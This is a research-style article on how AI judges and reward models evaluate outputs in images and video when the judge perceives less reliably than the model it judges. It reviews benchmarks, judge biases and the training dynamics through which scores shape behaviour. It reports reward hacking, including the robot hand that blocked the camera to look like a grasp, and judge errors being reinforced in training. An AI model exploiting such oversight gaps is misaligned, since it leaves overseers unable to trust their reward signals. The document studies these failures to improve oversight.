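# Overseeing AI outputs in images, sound and video when the overseer perceives less reliably than the system it judges

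## Judges, reward models and the assumption that checking is easier than producing

AI systems now caption photographs, answer questions about recordings, generate pictures and video, and control robots using camera input. Developers rely on judges to train and test these systems at scale. The judges are sometimes people but mostly other AI models. A judge has to see or hear the material for itself, and may perceive it less reliably than the system it judges.

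In an early, much-cited experiment, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it instead held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people watching. In a flat image from one camera, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

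Evaluators preferred clips that looked like grasping, and training made whatever they preferred more frequent, so the robot could have learned this behavior without any plan to deceive. More diligent evaluators would probably not have helped much, because the clips gave them so little information about depth.

### What a judge does

The policy is the model being trained or judged, and it produces the outputs. A judge is a model or person that scores those outputs or chooses between them, and a reward model is a judge whose scores are used to train a policy. For images and video, the judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text.

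In pointwise judgment, a judge scores one output alone, say from 1 to 5. In pairwise judgment, it picks the better of two. The two forms can be combined. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that scores each of two responses from 1 to 10 and must give them different scores, so its scores always show which response it judged better.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, write that model judges now filter training data, select outputs and supply reward. A mistake has different consequences in each role. If a judge misses a false caption when filtering, the caption stays in the next model's training data, and if it does so when selecting outputs, the caption reaches a user. For image generators, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a simple selection procedure that draws n candidate images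 for one prompt, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. Even this procedure selects somewhat for the judge's errors, because a larger n makes it more likely that the judge overrates one of the candidates. Using the scores as reward does so far more strongly, because they then change the policy itself.

### How scores become behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a policy receives a number for each attempt and shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. The method behind the robot hand, described in full in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), gets these numbers from people indirectly, because asking a person to score every attempt would take too much time. While the policy acts, people compare pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy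 trains on the reward model's predictions.

The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives clip A a total of r(A) and clip B a total of r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula has no term for what happened in the scene. If people consistently prefer the clip in which the hand blocks the view, the best-fitting reward model gives that clip the higher score, which is the correct result under the training objective.

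Much current training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each gets a score. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

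Suppose a policy writes four captions for a photograph of a kitchen and the judge scores them 5, 5, 2 and 2. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the captions receive +1, +1, −1 and −1. But one of the captions that scored 5 mentions a kettle that is not in the photograph. A claim that the content of an image, recording or video does not support is called a hallucination. The judge missed this one, so training reinforces the false caption as strongly as the accurate one. If the judge had given the false caption a 2, the accurate one would have received about +1.7 and the false one about −0.6. A single miss has little effect, but if the judge regularly misses small objects, every batch pushes the policy in the same direction.

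A proxy reward is a score that stands in for what the designers want. Reward hacking means raising that score without doing the intended task better, as in the robot hand example. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. This limits how far the policy can drift towards such solutions but does not correct the score. Training experiments such as *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examine *multimodal reward hacking*, where the proxy reward depends on a judge's reading of an image.

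Some rewards don't depend on a judge's perception. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, distinguishes rewards learned from human preferences, rewards from deterministic checks such as running a program's tests, and rewards from a stronger model acting as critic. It describes the deterministic checks as noise-free but limited in scope, and the critics as scalable but potentially biased. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of vision-language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, combines fixed rules with model judges. The rules score tasks that a rule can settle, partly to make reward hacking harder, and the judges score the rest by comparing each response with a reference answer. The reference answer helps a good deal, because a judge told that a photograph shows three cups does not have to count them. But someone has to produce that answer first, and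 no reference exists for most of what a policy might write about a picture.

In robotics, models now often do the judging that human evaluators did in 2017. *Large Reward Models* (2026) trains vision-language models to give robots several kinds of reward, including an estimate of progress and a judgment of whether the task is complete. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), a vision-language model watches video of a robot at four frames per second and answers "success" or "failure". It answers five times, and the robot's policy earns a reward if at least four answers are "success". This voting reduces random errors, but it would do little about errors caused by a hand between the camera and the object, since all five votes come from one model looking at the same frames.

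### Why checking should be easier, and where it might not be

The case for training on judgments assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. If it holds, people can train systems to do things they could not do themselves. For example, nearly everyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one, though few people could write down the joint movements involved.

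Leike's later essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* defends the principle with examples from a wider range of areas. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Most computer scientists also believe that some mathematical problems have solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, relies heavily on the principle. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike called it a common theme of the proposals.

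Both of Leike's texts give exceptions that bear directly on images and sound. The essay gives the example of nutritional supplements, whose contents buyers cannot check without laboratory equipment, so the market fills with poor products. A judge with weak vision is in a similar position. Leike and colleagues name yes-or-no questions, where the answer is so short that checking it takes as much work as finding it. To check the answer "yes" to "Is the valve open?", for example, a judge has to look at the valve, just as the policy did.

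They add that the advantage returns once the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are easier to evaluate than to produce. This seems right for a proof or a calculation, where a reader can go through the steps, but it is less convincing for a photograph. An explanation of why the valve is open might be "the handle lies parallel to the pipe", which is one more claim about the photograph and does not help a judge that cannot make out the handle. The judge eventually has to look at the photograph, so what matters is the perception gap, the difference between how reliably the judge and the policy read the same evidence. If the gap favours the policy, checking can be harder than producing.

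Models may even be better at making visual errors on purpose than at catching them. Park and colleagues build their training data by having a model insert small visual mistakes into correct answers. One reason they give is that models insert such mistakes with more control and precision than they detect them.

Some claims about images are still easier to check than to produce. If a caption mentions a small boat in the upper left corner, the judge can go straight to that corner, while the policy had to search the whole picture. A claim that there are no boats, or a count of birds in a flock, doesn't narrow the search in this way. The size of the error also matters. According to *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), people spot an invented main object at a glance but have great trouble verifying textures, slight misplacements and misread small print. Whether checking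 is easier than producing therefore depends on the claim, and the advantage is often smallest for the claims that most need checking.

### Three ways to fall short

Overseers commonly lack access to the evidence, as when a ball touches the line between two of the frames that the judge receives. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models receive one frame per second of video by default, which may lose detail in fast action, and the sound is reduced to a single channel, so a judge working from that input cannot use stereo to tell which side a voice came from. In September, Doshi and Lučić (2026) announced a newer mode, in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, that lets the model choose which moments to inspect and how closely. This reduces the problem if the model chooses the right moments. Some judges receive no pictures at all. Islam and Song (2026) note in *PlaylistEval*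 that text-only judges often grade systems that answer questions about long videos. The evaluators of the robot hand were in a roughly similar position, because their clips left out most of the depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites that case as a forerunner of its mathematical theory of evaluators who observe only part of what a policy does.

An overseer may also have the evidence and misread it. For example, a judge might count three screws in a photograph that shows four, and so approve a caption that says three. In such cases the judge needs better perception, or some substitute for it, rather than extra frames.

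The overseer may also read the evidence correctly but leave it out of the verdict. For example, a judge may correctly identify a car as blue when asked directly, yet prefer a well-written answer that calls it red. To distinguish this failure from misreading, Park and colleagues find a case where the judge fails to mark down an answer with a visual error, then put the visual question to the judge on its own. If the judge gets the question wrong, they attribute the failure to perception. If it gets the question right, they conclude that it anchored on the answer's text. The split is approximate because a correct reply to a direct question is only a proxy for what the judge perceived while judging.

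Grounding, the general term for what is missing in the last case, is the dependence of an answer or verdict on what the image, sound or video contains. Khanbayov and Kurban define it causally, as how much the verdict changes when the image changes and the text stays fixed. A judge whose verdicts would stay the same whatever the picture showed has no grounding. It can still do well if fluent or detailed answers also tend to be correct, and Kumar and colleagues define *visual grounding failure* as better-than-chance accuracy from a judge that ignores the images. Such a judge may rely on a language prior, an expectation learned from text about what is usually true, such as that bananas are yellow or kitchens have kettles. A judge can also be fully grounded and always wrong, if it reads every image perfectly but gives the opposite of the correct verdict.

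### Judging text about an image, and judging the image

Judges of images, sound and video have two different tasks. They either compare text the policy wrote about an image or recording with the material itself, or compare an image, recording or video the policy generated with the request. Two surveys of the field, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) and the related-work section of *Omni-Reward* (2025), show that benchmarks for judges mostly keep these tasks separate.

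When a model produces text about an image, the image is fixed, and whether the text is correct is usually a matter of fact. But a judge can seem competent without looking at the image, by relying on cues such as the text's length, tone and confidence. A judge comparing two images generated from the same prompt has to look at them, because the accompanying text is identical. It may still attend to the wrong features, and reward a glossy picture with five chairs when the prompt asked for six.

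Generated images also raise questions of taste, which may have no correct answer. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) describes a family of image and video generators whose image model was trained against a reward model to improve visual quality and realism. The reward model was built from a vision-language model and trained on real images and the generator's own outputs, with a heuristic in place of the usual human annotation. Such a reward model can misperceive an image, but it can also have learned a preference that viewers do not share, and it is hard to tell from the score alone which has happened.

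Robot video belongs with the generated material because the policy's behaviour determines what the video shows. A captioning policy can change only its claim about an image, but a robot can also change the evidence, for example by moving its hand in front of the camera. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* adds a further step between the judge and the event by using video from a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the camera would show. If the simulator shows a successful grasp that would have failed on the real robot, the judge can read every frame correctly and still reward it.

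## What hallucination and perception benchmarks measure

Most of what researchers know about how well models read images comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that have models describe pictures or answer questions about them. The models in these tests aren't judging anyone else's work, but a model that miscounts a dog's legs when asked about them will probably also miscount them when checking a caption that mentions them, so the scores are a reasonable place to start.

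### From captions to paired images

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced CHAIR, an early and still familiar measure, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It measures the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are absent from the image. Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a bench with a bicycle, a dog and a small paper cup, and a model writes, "A woman sits on a blue bench beside her bicycle and a cup, while a dog and a cat watch her." The caption mentions six objects, and only the cat is absent, so the score is 1/6, or about 17%. Lower scores are better. A companion score gives the share of captions with at least one invented object, which would include this caption.

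The program that calculates CHAIR doesn't use the photograph itself. It compares the caption's words with 80 types of object that people marked in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. If the annotators overlooked the paper cup, the program counts a correct mention of it as a hallucination, and the score doubles to 2/6. If the bench is really green, the score doesn't change, because CHAIR doesn't check colours. It also doesn't check for lamp posts, which are not among the 80 types. A model can get a perfect score by writing only "a woman on a bench".

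POPE, from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), asks a model yes-or-no questions about single objects instead of asking it for a caption. Half of the objects are in the image and half are not. For a photograph of a bench, a bicycle and a dog, the questions might cover those three objects plus a cat, a car and a backpack. A model that wrongly answers yes for the cat and gets the rest right scores 5/6, or 83%, and a model that always answers yes scores 50%. In the hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture, so a model that relies on what it expects to be there will tend to answer yes.

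CHAIR and POPE can give conflicting results for the same model. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Han and colleagues in which a model invented objects in long captions, then correctly denied they were there when the researchers asked about them directly. A model that invents objects in its captions could therefore still get full marks on POPE.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?*, report that a model correctly said a picture contained no cat, but described one when asked what colour the cat was. Their benchmark, MAD-Bench, has 1,000 prompts with false information of this kind. GPT-4V and GPT-4o each answered about 82% of them without being misled, while all but one of the other 17 models did so for about half or fewer.

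HallusionBench (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) detects models that answer from memory by asking the same question about two versions of an image, one edited to reverse the correct answer. For example, in the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical circles appear to differ in size because of the circles around them. A model that knows the illusion can say the circles are equal without using the image, but it will be wrong about a version in which they differ. Such a model gets half the questions right, but it scores zero under the stricter scoring, which gives credit only for getting both versions right.

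In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran a test like this on six classic illusions. GPT-4.1 was right about 92% of the originals and 5% of the altered versions. A model that guessed would have scored about 50% on each, so GPT-4.1's 49% average doesn't show that it was guessing. The paper's comparison of older benchmarks lists GPT-4V's 31.4% as the top score on HallusionBench.

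### Who grades the answers

A program can grade yes-or-no answers, but free text usually needs a person or a model to grade it, and in most cases a model does. MAD-Bench used GPT-4o, which had also written the questions and was one of the models tested. Qian and colleagues checked 500 of its grades by hand and agreed with 98% of them. That agreement is good, but GPT-4o only had to decide whether a response had accepted the false premise in the question.

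Some graders never receive the image. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to compare each answer with a human-verified reference. This should work well for its questions, which each have one short correct answer.

Long descriptions are harder to grade this way. In MMHal-Bench (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 reads a list of the image's contents and a human-written answer, then decides whether a response contains a hallucination. Suppose the list for the bench photograph reads "woman, bench, bicycle, dog", and a response correctly mentions a paper cup as well. The grader has no way to check whether the cup is there. It could treat everything off the list as invented, which would penalize correct details. Or it could accept whatever sounds plausible, but then it would accept an invented cup and might reject a real parrot on the handlebars,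 so a language prior would affect the grading. Better descriptions make the problem worse, because they include more details that the annotators never wrote down.

### Current scores

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) tested six frontier systems on 55 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six on every skill in this table except video understanding, where Muse Spark 1.3 led with 75.6.

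| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Video understanding | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

Differences between models matter as much for oversight as their distance from human performance. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 70.0 at telling similar things apart, 16 points below Astra. If a developer used Fable 5 to judge Astra's descriptions of fine detail, the judge would perceive that detail less reliably than the model it was judging. The two models are almost level at reading text, with scores of 97.5 and 98.1.

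Scores on other tests are much lower. HumanSightBench has 2,876 questions that three people each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra again came first, but it solved only 65.6% of them, even though Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right. It scored 27.5% on the counting questions. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.7% on HumanSightBench's counting questions but 62.4% on those of another test, PerceptionBench.

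Much of this difference probably arises because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. The 27.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra counts correctly in ordinary photographs, but it does show that even the best models still miss some things that people see easily. When a judge is used in training, a small class of consistent mistakes like these can matter more than its average score suggests.

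Small details remain a problem on professional images as well. *MarrBench* (2026) tests models on classic vision tasks such as tracing outlines and marking defects. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 overall, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each scored 60.2, though the margins of error overlap widely. One image shows a circuit board with two defects, a solder bridge and a thin trace. Gemini marked both, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol missed the thin trace.

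### Not perceiving, or not using what is perceived

Models that answer questions about images can fail in the same two ways that judges do, by misreading the image or by not using what they read. Researchers disagree about how much each failure contributes to wrong answers.

Vo and colleagues showed five leading models of 2025 pictures of familiar things with one feature changed, such as a dog with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes or a chessboard with a piece missing. The models made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures. Their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17%, and about three-quarters of their answers would have been right for the normal version. When the researchers removed the background, accuracy rose to 38%, which suggests that recognizing the scene helps trigger the remembered answer.

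To test whether poor perception could explain this, the researchers trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the output of the vision encoder in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The encoder turns pixels into numbers for the language model. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95% of the time, and a probe on the language model's last layer did so 89% of the time. The model's own answers were right only half the time, because it nearly always answered "four".

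Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, reach a similar conclusion with ten older open models and 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. They measured how much a model's internal state for the blue banana differed from its state for a yellow one. The difference was similar whether the model answered correctly or not. Depending on the model, the average in successful cases was between 0.81 and 1.20 times that in failures. If models answered "yellow" because they registered the blue only weakly, the difference should have been smaller in failures. The researchers conclude that the models register the colour but expectation then outweighs it.

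Some of their other evidence is weaker. Across seven models, the lead of "blue" over "yellow" in the final layer has a correlation of 0.85 with success, but a strong correlation is almost inevitable because a model succeeds when "blue" leads at that layer. The researchers also copied internal states from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run, which changed between 60% and 84% of the answers to "yellow". This shows that the layers they chose carry the colour, but not why a model fails, because the copying in effect gives the model a yellow banana to look at.

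A probe learns one distinction from many labelled examples. If it succeeds, the information is present in some form, but the model may be unable to use it in that form.

Other results are better explained by poor perception. The models that Vo and colleagues tested recognized altered logos 18% of the time on shoes but under 1% of the time on cars, where the logos take up much less of the picture. In *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on altered images was 69% when the correct count was two and 20% when it was seven or more. The best evidence that models perceive features without using them concerns large, obvious features such as the colour of a banana, so it doesn't justify assuming that GPT-6.1 Sol also registered the thin trace on the circuit board.

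CounterCount shows that newer models still sometimes answer from memory. It has 554 pairs of normal and altered images, most showing only a few things to count. People counted correctly in 97.5% of the altered images. The 16 models, mostly running without extended reasoning, averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their mistakes on altered images, they gave the normal count. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Missing parts fooled models much more often than extra ones. When an edit removed something, such as one of a dog's legs, models gave the normal count about two-thirds of the time.

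### Whether looking again helps

If a model has registered a detail without using it, telling it to look again might be enough to make it use that detail. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 800 pairs of similar images, taken from or based on mathematics and general academic tests. A model reasoned about one image, and the researchers then swapped in the other, which had a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

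The largest model tested, a version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason at length, normally got 88.8% right but got 34.1% after the image was swapped, mostly because it continued as if the first image were still there. When a user gave nearly the same instruction in a new message, accuracy returned to 85.4%. The model's attention to the image also rose much more after the user's message than after its own reminder. In a smaller Qwen3-VL model, artificially doubling the attention to the image raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%.

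These effects are large, and the studies of altered objects found much smaller ones. Vo and colleagues report that asking models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, helped very little. Alzahrani and colleagues warned models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw, which raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Qian and colleagues added a long instruction to check the question against the image, and GPT-4V's score on their benchmark rose from 83% to 92%. But four of the five models given this instruction got worse on the counting questions, of which there were only 32.

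Different things probably mislead the models in the two cases. In the swap experiment, it is the model's own earlier reasoning, which is out of date. The new image is no harder than the old one, and the same Qwen model gets 84.4% right when it sees the new image fresh, so a user's message only has to make it look. With a five-legged dog, the picture itself creates the misleading expectation, and a second look is likely to bring it back. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. This supports the explanation, since it means the models were misled by recognizing the bird rather than by reading its name.

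More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. It raised the scores of four models in CounterCount by an average of 3.8 points. For the reasoning models that Vo and colleagues tested without image tools, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell. In the swap experiment, models trained to reason at length did much worse than their ordinary counterparts, and keeping more of the earlier reasoning made the failure worse. Results on model size also conflict. Larger models in two of the families that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested followed the image more often, while Vo and colleagues found more bias in the larger models of two other families.

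Measuring a judge may not require settling the dispute. Khanbayov and Kurban define a judge's reading of an image as whatever value its verdict uses, so a detail the judge missed and a detail it outweighed count the same. The distinction matters more for improving the judge. If it missed a detail, it needs a sharper image or a better vision encoder, but if it saw the detail and didn't use it, training or a different prompt might help.

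### Producing what one cannot check

The generative AI paradox, named in a 2023 paper by West, Lu and colleagues, is the idea that a model might be better at producing something than at understanding it. They gave people and models the same tasks in two forms, producing an output and answering questions about one. Models often matched or beat people at producing but did worse than people on the questions. People's understanding usually kept up with what they could produce. For images, separate systems made the pictures and answered the questions, so the result could not show that a single system makes pictures it can't interpret.

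Many systems now both generate images and assess image quality. Rasheed and colleagues scored several on both skills and found them only loosely related. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far below Muse Spark 1.3 on generation (67.4 to 92.4) but slightly above it on assessment (79.5 to 78.4). The two scales differ, so comparing a model's two scores doesn't show whether it generates images better than it assesses them. The results do suggest that developers shouldn't choose a model to judge images based on how well it generates them.

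Altered images allow a more direct but imperfect comparison. Vo and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw the animals with extra legs, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro did not count the legs correctly in any of the drawings. But people had selected the successful drawings, and the image generators also had trouble with unusual counts. When asked for an Audi logo with five rings, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four.

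MAD-Bench comes closest to testing a model on its own work. GPT-4o wrote the misleading questions, people removed the unsuitable ones, and GPT-4o was then misled by about 18% of the rest. This fits Park and colleagues' observation that models insert visual errors more reliably than they detect them. Han and colleagues' captioning experiment points the other way, since the model could correctly reject objects it had just invented. Neither result is general enough to show whether models usually check better or worse than they produce.

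### From answering questions to judging answers

POPE uses neutral questions about whether an object is in an image, but a judge reads an answer that asserts that the object is there. The judge's task is closer to MAD-Bench, whose questions contain false claims. Several models that handle neutral questions well did badly on it. A high score on neutral questions may therefore overstate how well a model would check captions.

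A judge may also share the policy's bias toward what an object normally looks like. In CounterCount, the average model gave the normal count for 39% of the altered images. If a policy writes that a five-legged dog has four legs, a judge with that error rate would agree about two times in five. Adding a second judge would help less than its accuracy suggests, because models tend to err toward the same normal count.

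It is less clear how the policy's reasoning affects a judge that reads it before giving a verdict. Shi and colleagues found that a model's own reasoning can keep it from noticing a changed image, but they did not test reasoning written by another model. A judge usually receives the policy's reasoning in a user's message with an instruction to evaluate it, and this resembles the condition in which accuracy recovered. Question-answering benchmarks also can't measure a preference for well-written answers, because they include no second answer for comparison.

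The circuit board example shows that it is hard to predict a model's verdict from its perception score. Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol had to judge Gemini's answer, which marked both defects. GPT-6.1 Sol missed the thin trace on its own, so it might treat Gemini's mark there as a mistake and prefer a less complete answer. But the mark also shows where to look, and GPT-6.1 Sol might see the trace once it examines that spot. MarrBench measures whether a model can find the defect unaided, so its score is consistent with either outcome.

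## How often model judges agree with human preferences

The most direct way to learn how well a model judges is to compare its verdicts with people's. Each test item consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response people preferred. The judge receives only the prompt and the two responses, and picks a response. Its accuracy is the share of items on which it picks the response people preferred.

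Random guessing would score 50%, so these scores overstate how often judges can tell which output people prefer. A judge that could identify the preferred output in half the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 75%, which is about what the best image judges score.

Many judges also favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. Benchmarks often deal with this by showing each pair in both orders and counting both verdicts, so a judge that always picks the first response is right once per pair and scores 50%.

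VL-RewardBench, from 2024, was an early benchmark for models that judge answers to questions about images. According to *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), it has 1,250 items covering general questions, hallucinations and complex reasoning. MJ-Bench, also from 2024, tests judges of generated images. On Multimodal RewardBench, from early 2025, the best judges scored 72%. Such tests are still hard for somewhat newer models. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports averages of 69.5% for GPT-5 and 67.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro over six benchmarks, including VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. Two of the six require the judge to pick the best of four responses, which lowers the averages.

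### How Multimodal RewardBench 2 chose its pairs

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader successor. It has four tasks with 1,000 pairs each, and the responses come from 23 models and agents. Three of the tasks are generating images from text prompts, editing images, and producing "interleaved" responses that mix text and generated images, such as an illustrated story. The fourth is reasoning about images.

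For the first three tasks, nine models judged every candidate pair in both orders. If at least 90% of their verdicts agreed, the researchers dropped the pair as too easy. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair. The researchers also dropped pairs on which the annotators differed widely, had no clear preference or tied. About half of the rated pairs remained.

Annotators agreed with one another on 95.6% of the pairs that were kept. Hu and colleagues contrast the judges' scores with human performance of over 90%, but that figure comes from pairs they kept because people agreed on them. It doesn't measure how often one person would match the majority on an ordinary pair.

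The reasoning task differs in that its questions have known answers. The preferred response gives the right answer, and three annotators found no major errors in its reasoning. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the other response gives a wrong answer, and in the rest it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. This part of the benchmark therefore measures whether judges recognize correct work, and taste matters much less.

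### Scores on images

The table gives accuracy in per cent. MJ1 is the judge that Kumar and colleagues trained, and the other rows come from Hu and colleagues.

| Judge | Text to image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
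| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

GPT-4o, which developers have often used as a judge, was barely better than chance at reasoning. Training on examples of judgments raised MJ1's score by more than 18 points from the 58.5% average of the small open Qwen3-VL model it started as.

Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, tested some later models on the first two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.8% on text to image and 71.7% on editing, GPT-5.4 scored 67.5% and 68.5%, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 72.7% and 73.7%. Their own small judges, one for each task, scored 72.0% and 75.4%. Their scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro are identical to those Hu and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro, so they may not be new measurements. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5, possibly because the two teams used different prompts. All these models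 are older than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, and current frontier models may do better.

How the researchers chose the pairs also affects the ranking. Nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, screened the pairs. In a check on about 400 pairs, the consensus of the nine matched human preferences on 88.3% of the pairs it would drop and 73.5% of those it would keep. Screening therefore removed many pairs that these models got right. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't one of the nine, which may explain part of its lead.

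Scores on pairs of outputs from the same model are the most relevant to training, because methods like GRPO compare several outputs of one policy. These pairs make up 57% of MMRB2, and judges score lower on them in the three generation tasks. In the text-to-image task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.7% when the images came from different models and 70.4% when they came from the same one. On interleaved responses, GPT-5 scored 82.1% on different-model pairs and 69.4% on same-model pairs.

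Asking a judge repeatedly helps little. Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts, which raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by only about one point and didn't help the Qwen3-VL models. Voting would have helped much more if the judges had usually chosen correctly on hard pairs and only sometimes made mistakes.

Judges with these scores are still useful for selecting outputs. In one experiment, seven judges each chose the best of eight responses, and those with higher MMRB2 scores generally chose better. When GPT-5 chose among GPT-4o's responses, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a visual reasoning test, rose from 32% to 45%. But training exploits a judge's errors much more than choosing among eight responses does, so this result doesn't show that the same judges would be safe to use as reward models.

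### When only one answer includes a picture

Some responses in the reasoning task include pictures, such as an enlarged part of the photograph, while others are only text. Hu and colleagues looked separately at pairs in which just one response had a picture. In 200 of these pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong. The response with the picture was right in 100 and wrong in the other 100. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

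| Judge | Right answer has the picture | Right answer is text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-4o chose the response with the picture about 80% of the time when that response was right and about 82% of the time when it was wrong, so its choices on these pairs did not indicate which answer was correct. GPT-5 did better, but it still chose the response with the picture in 60% of the pairs where the text-only answer was right.

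GPT-4o's average over the two groups is 49%, which looks like guessing, because the groups are the same size and its bias toward responses with pictures cancels out. On a benchmark where responses with pictures were usually right, the same bias would have given it a high score.

Judges may favor responses with pictures because they rely on the picture when they can't tell which answer is right. GPT-4o picked the right answer 50.4% of the time when both responses had pictures and 56.5% when neither did. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 80% in both cases and had a much smaller bias. But GPT-5 was at least as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro on these pairs and had a larger bias, so weak judgment can't be the whole explanation. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told judges to consider depth and level of detail, and a picture can look like extra detail.

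It's unclear whether the judges examined the pictures. A judge could show this bias because of what an enlarged crop showed, or merely because the response included one. Either way, training a policy with GPT-4o as the judge would reward adding pictures whether or not they helped.

MMRB2 also includes 37 pairs with questions from V*, which tests perception of small details in large photographs. The largest Qwen3-VL model was right in 31% of its verdicts on these pairs, compared with 76% on pairs from MuirBench, whose questions involve several images. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the difference is consistent with the trouble models have with small details when they answer questions themselves.

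### Answers about video

Judges do worse on answers about video. *VideoRewardBench* (2025) tests them on about 1,560 pairs covering perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compiles results on this benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.6%, the highest of the general-purpose models, and VideoDRM, a judge that Wei and colleagues trained, scored 64.7%. In one of the two perception categories, no judge scored above 56.2%.

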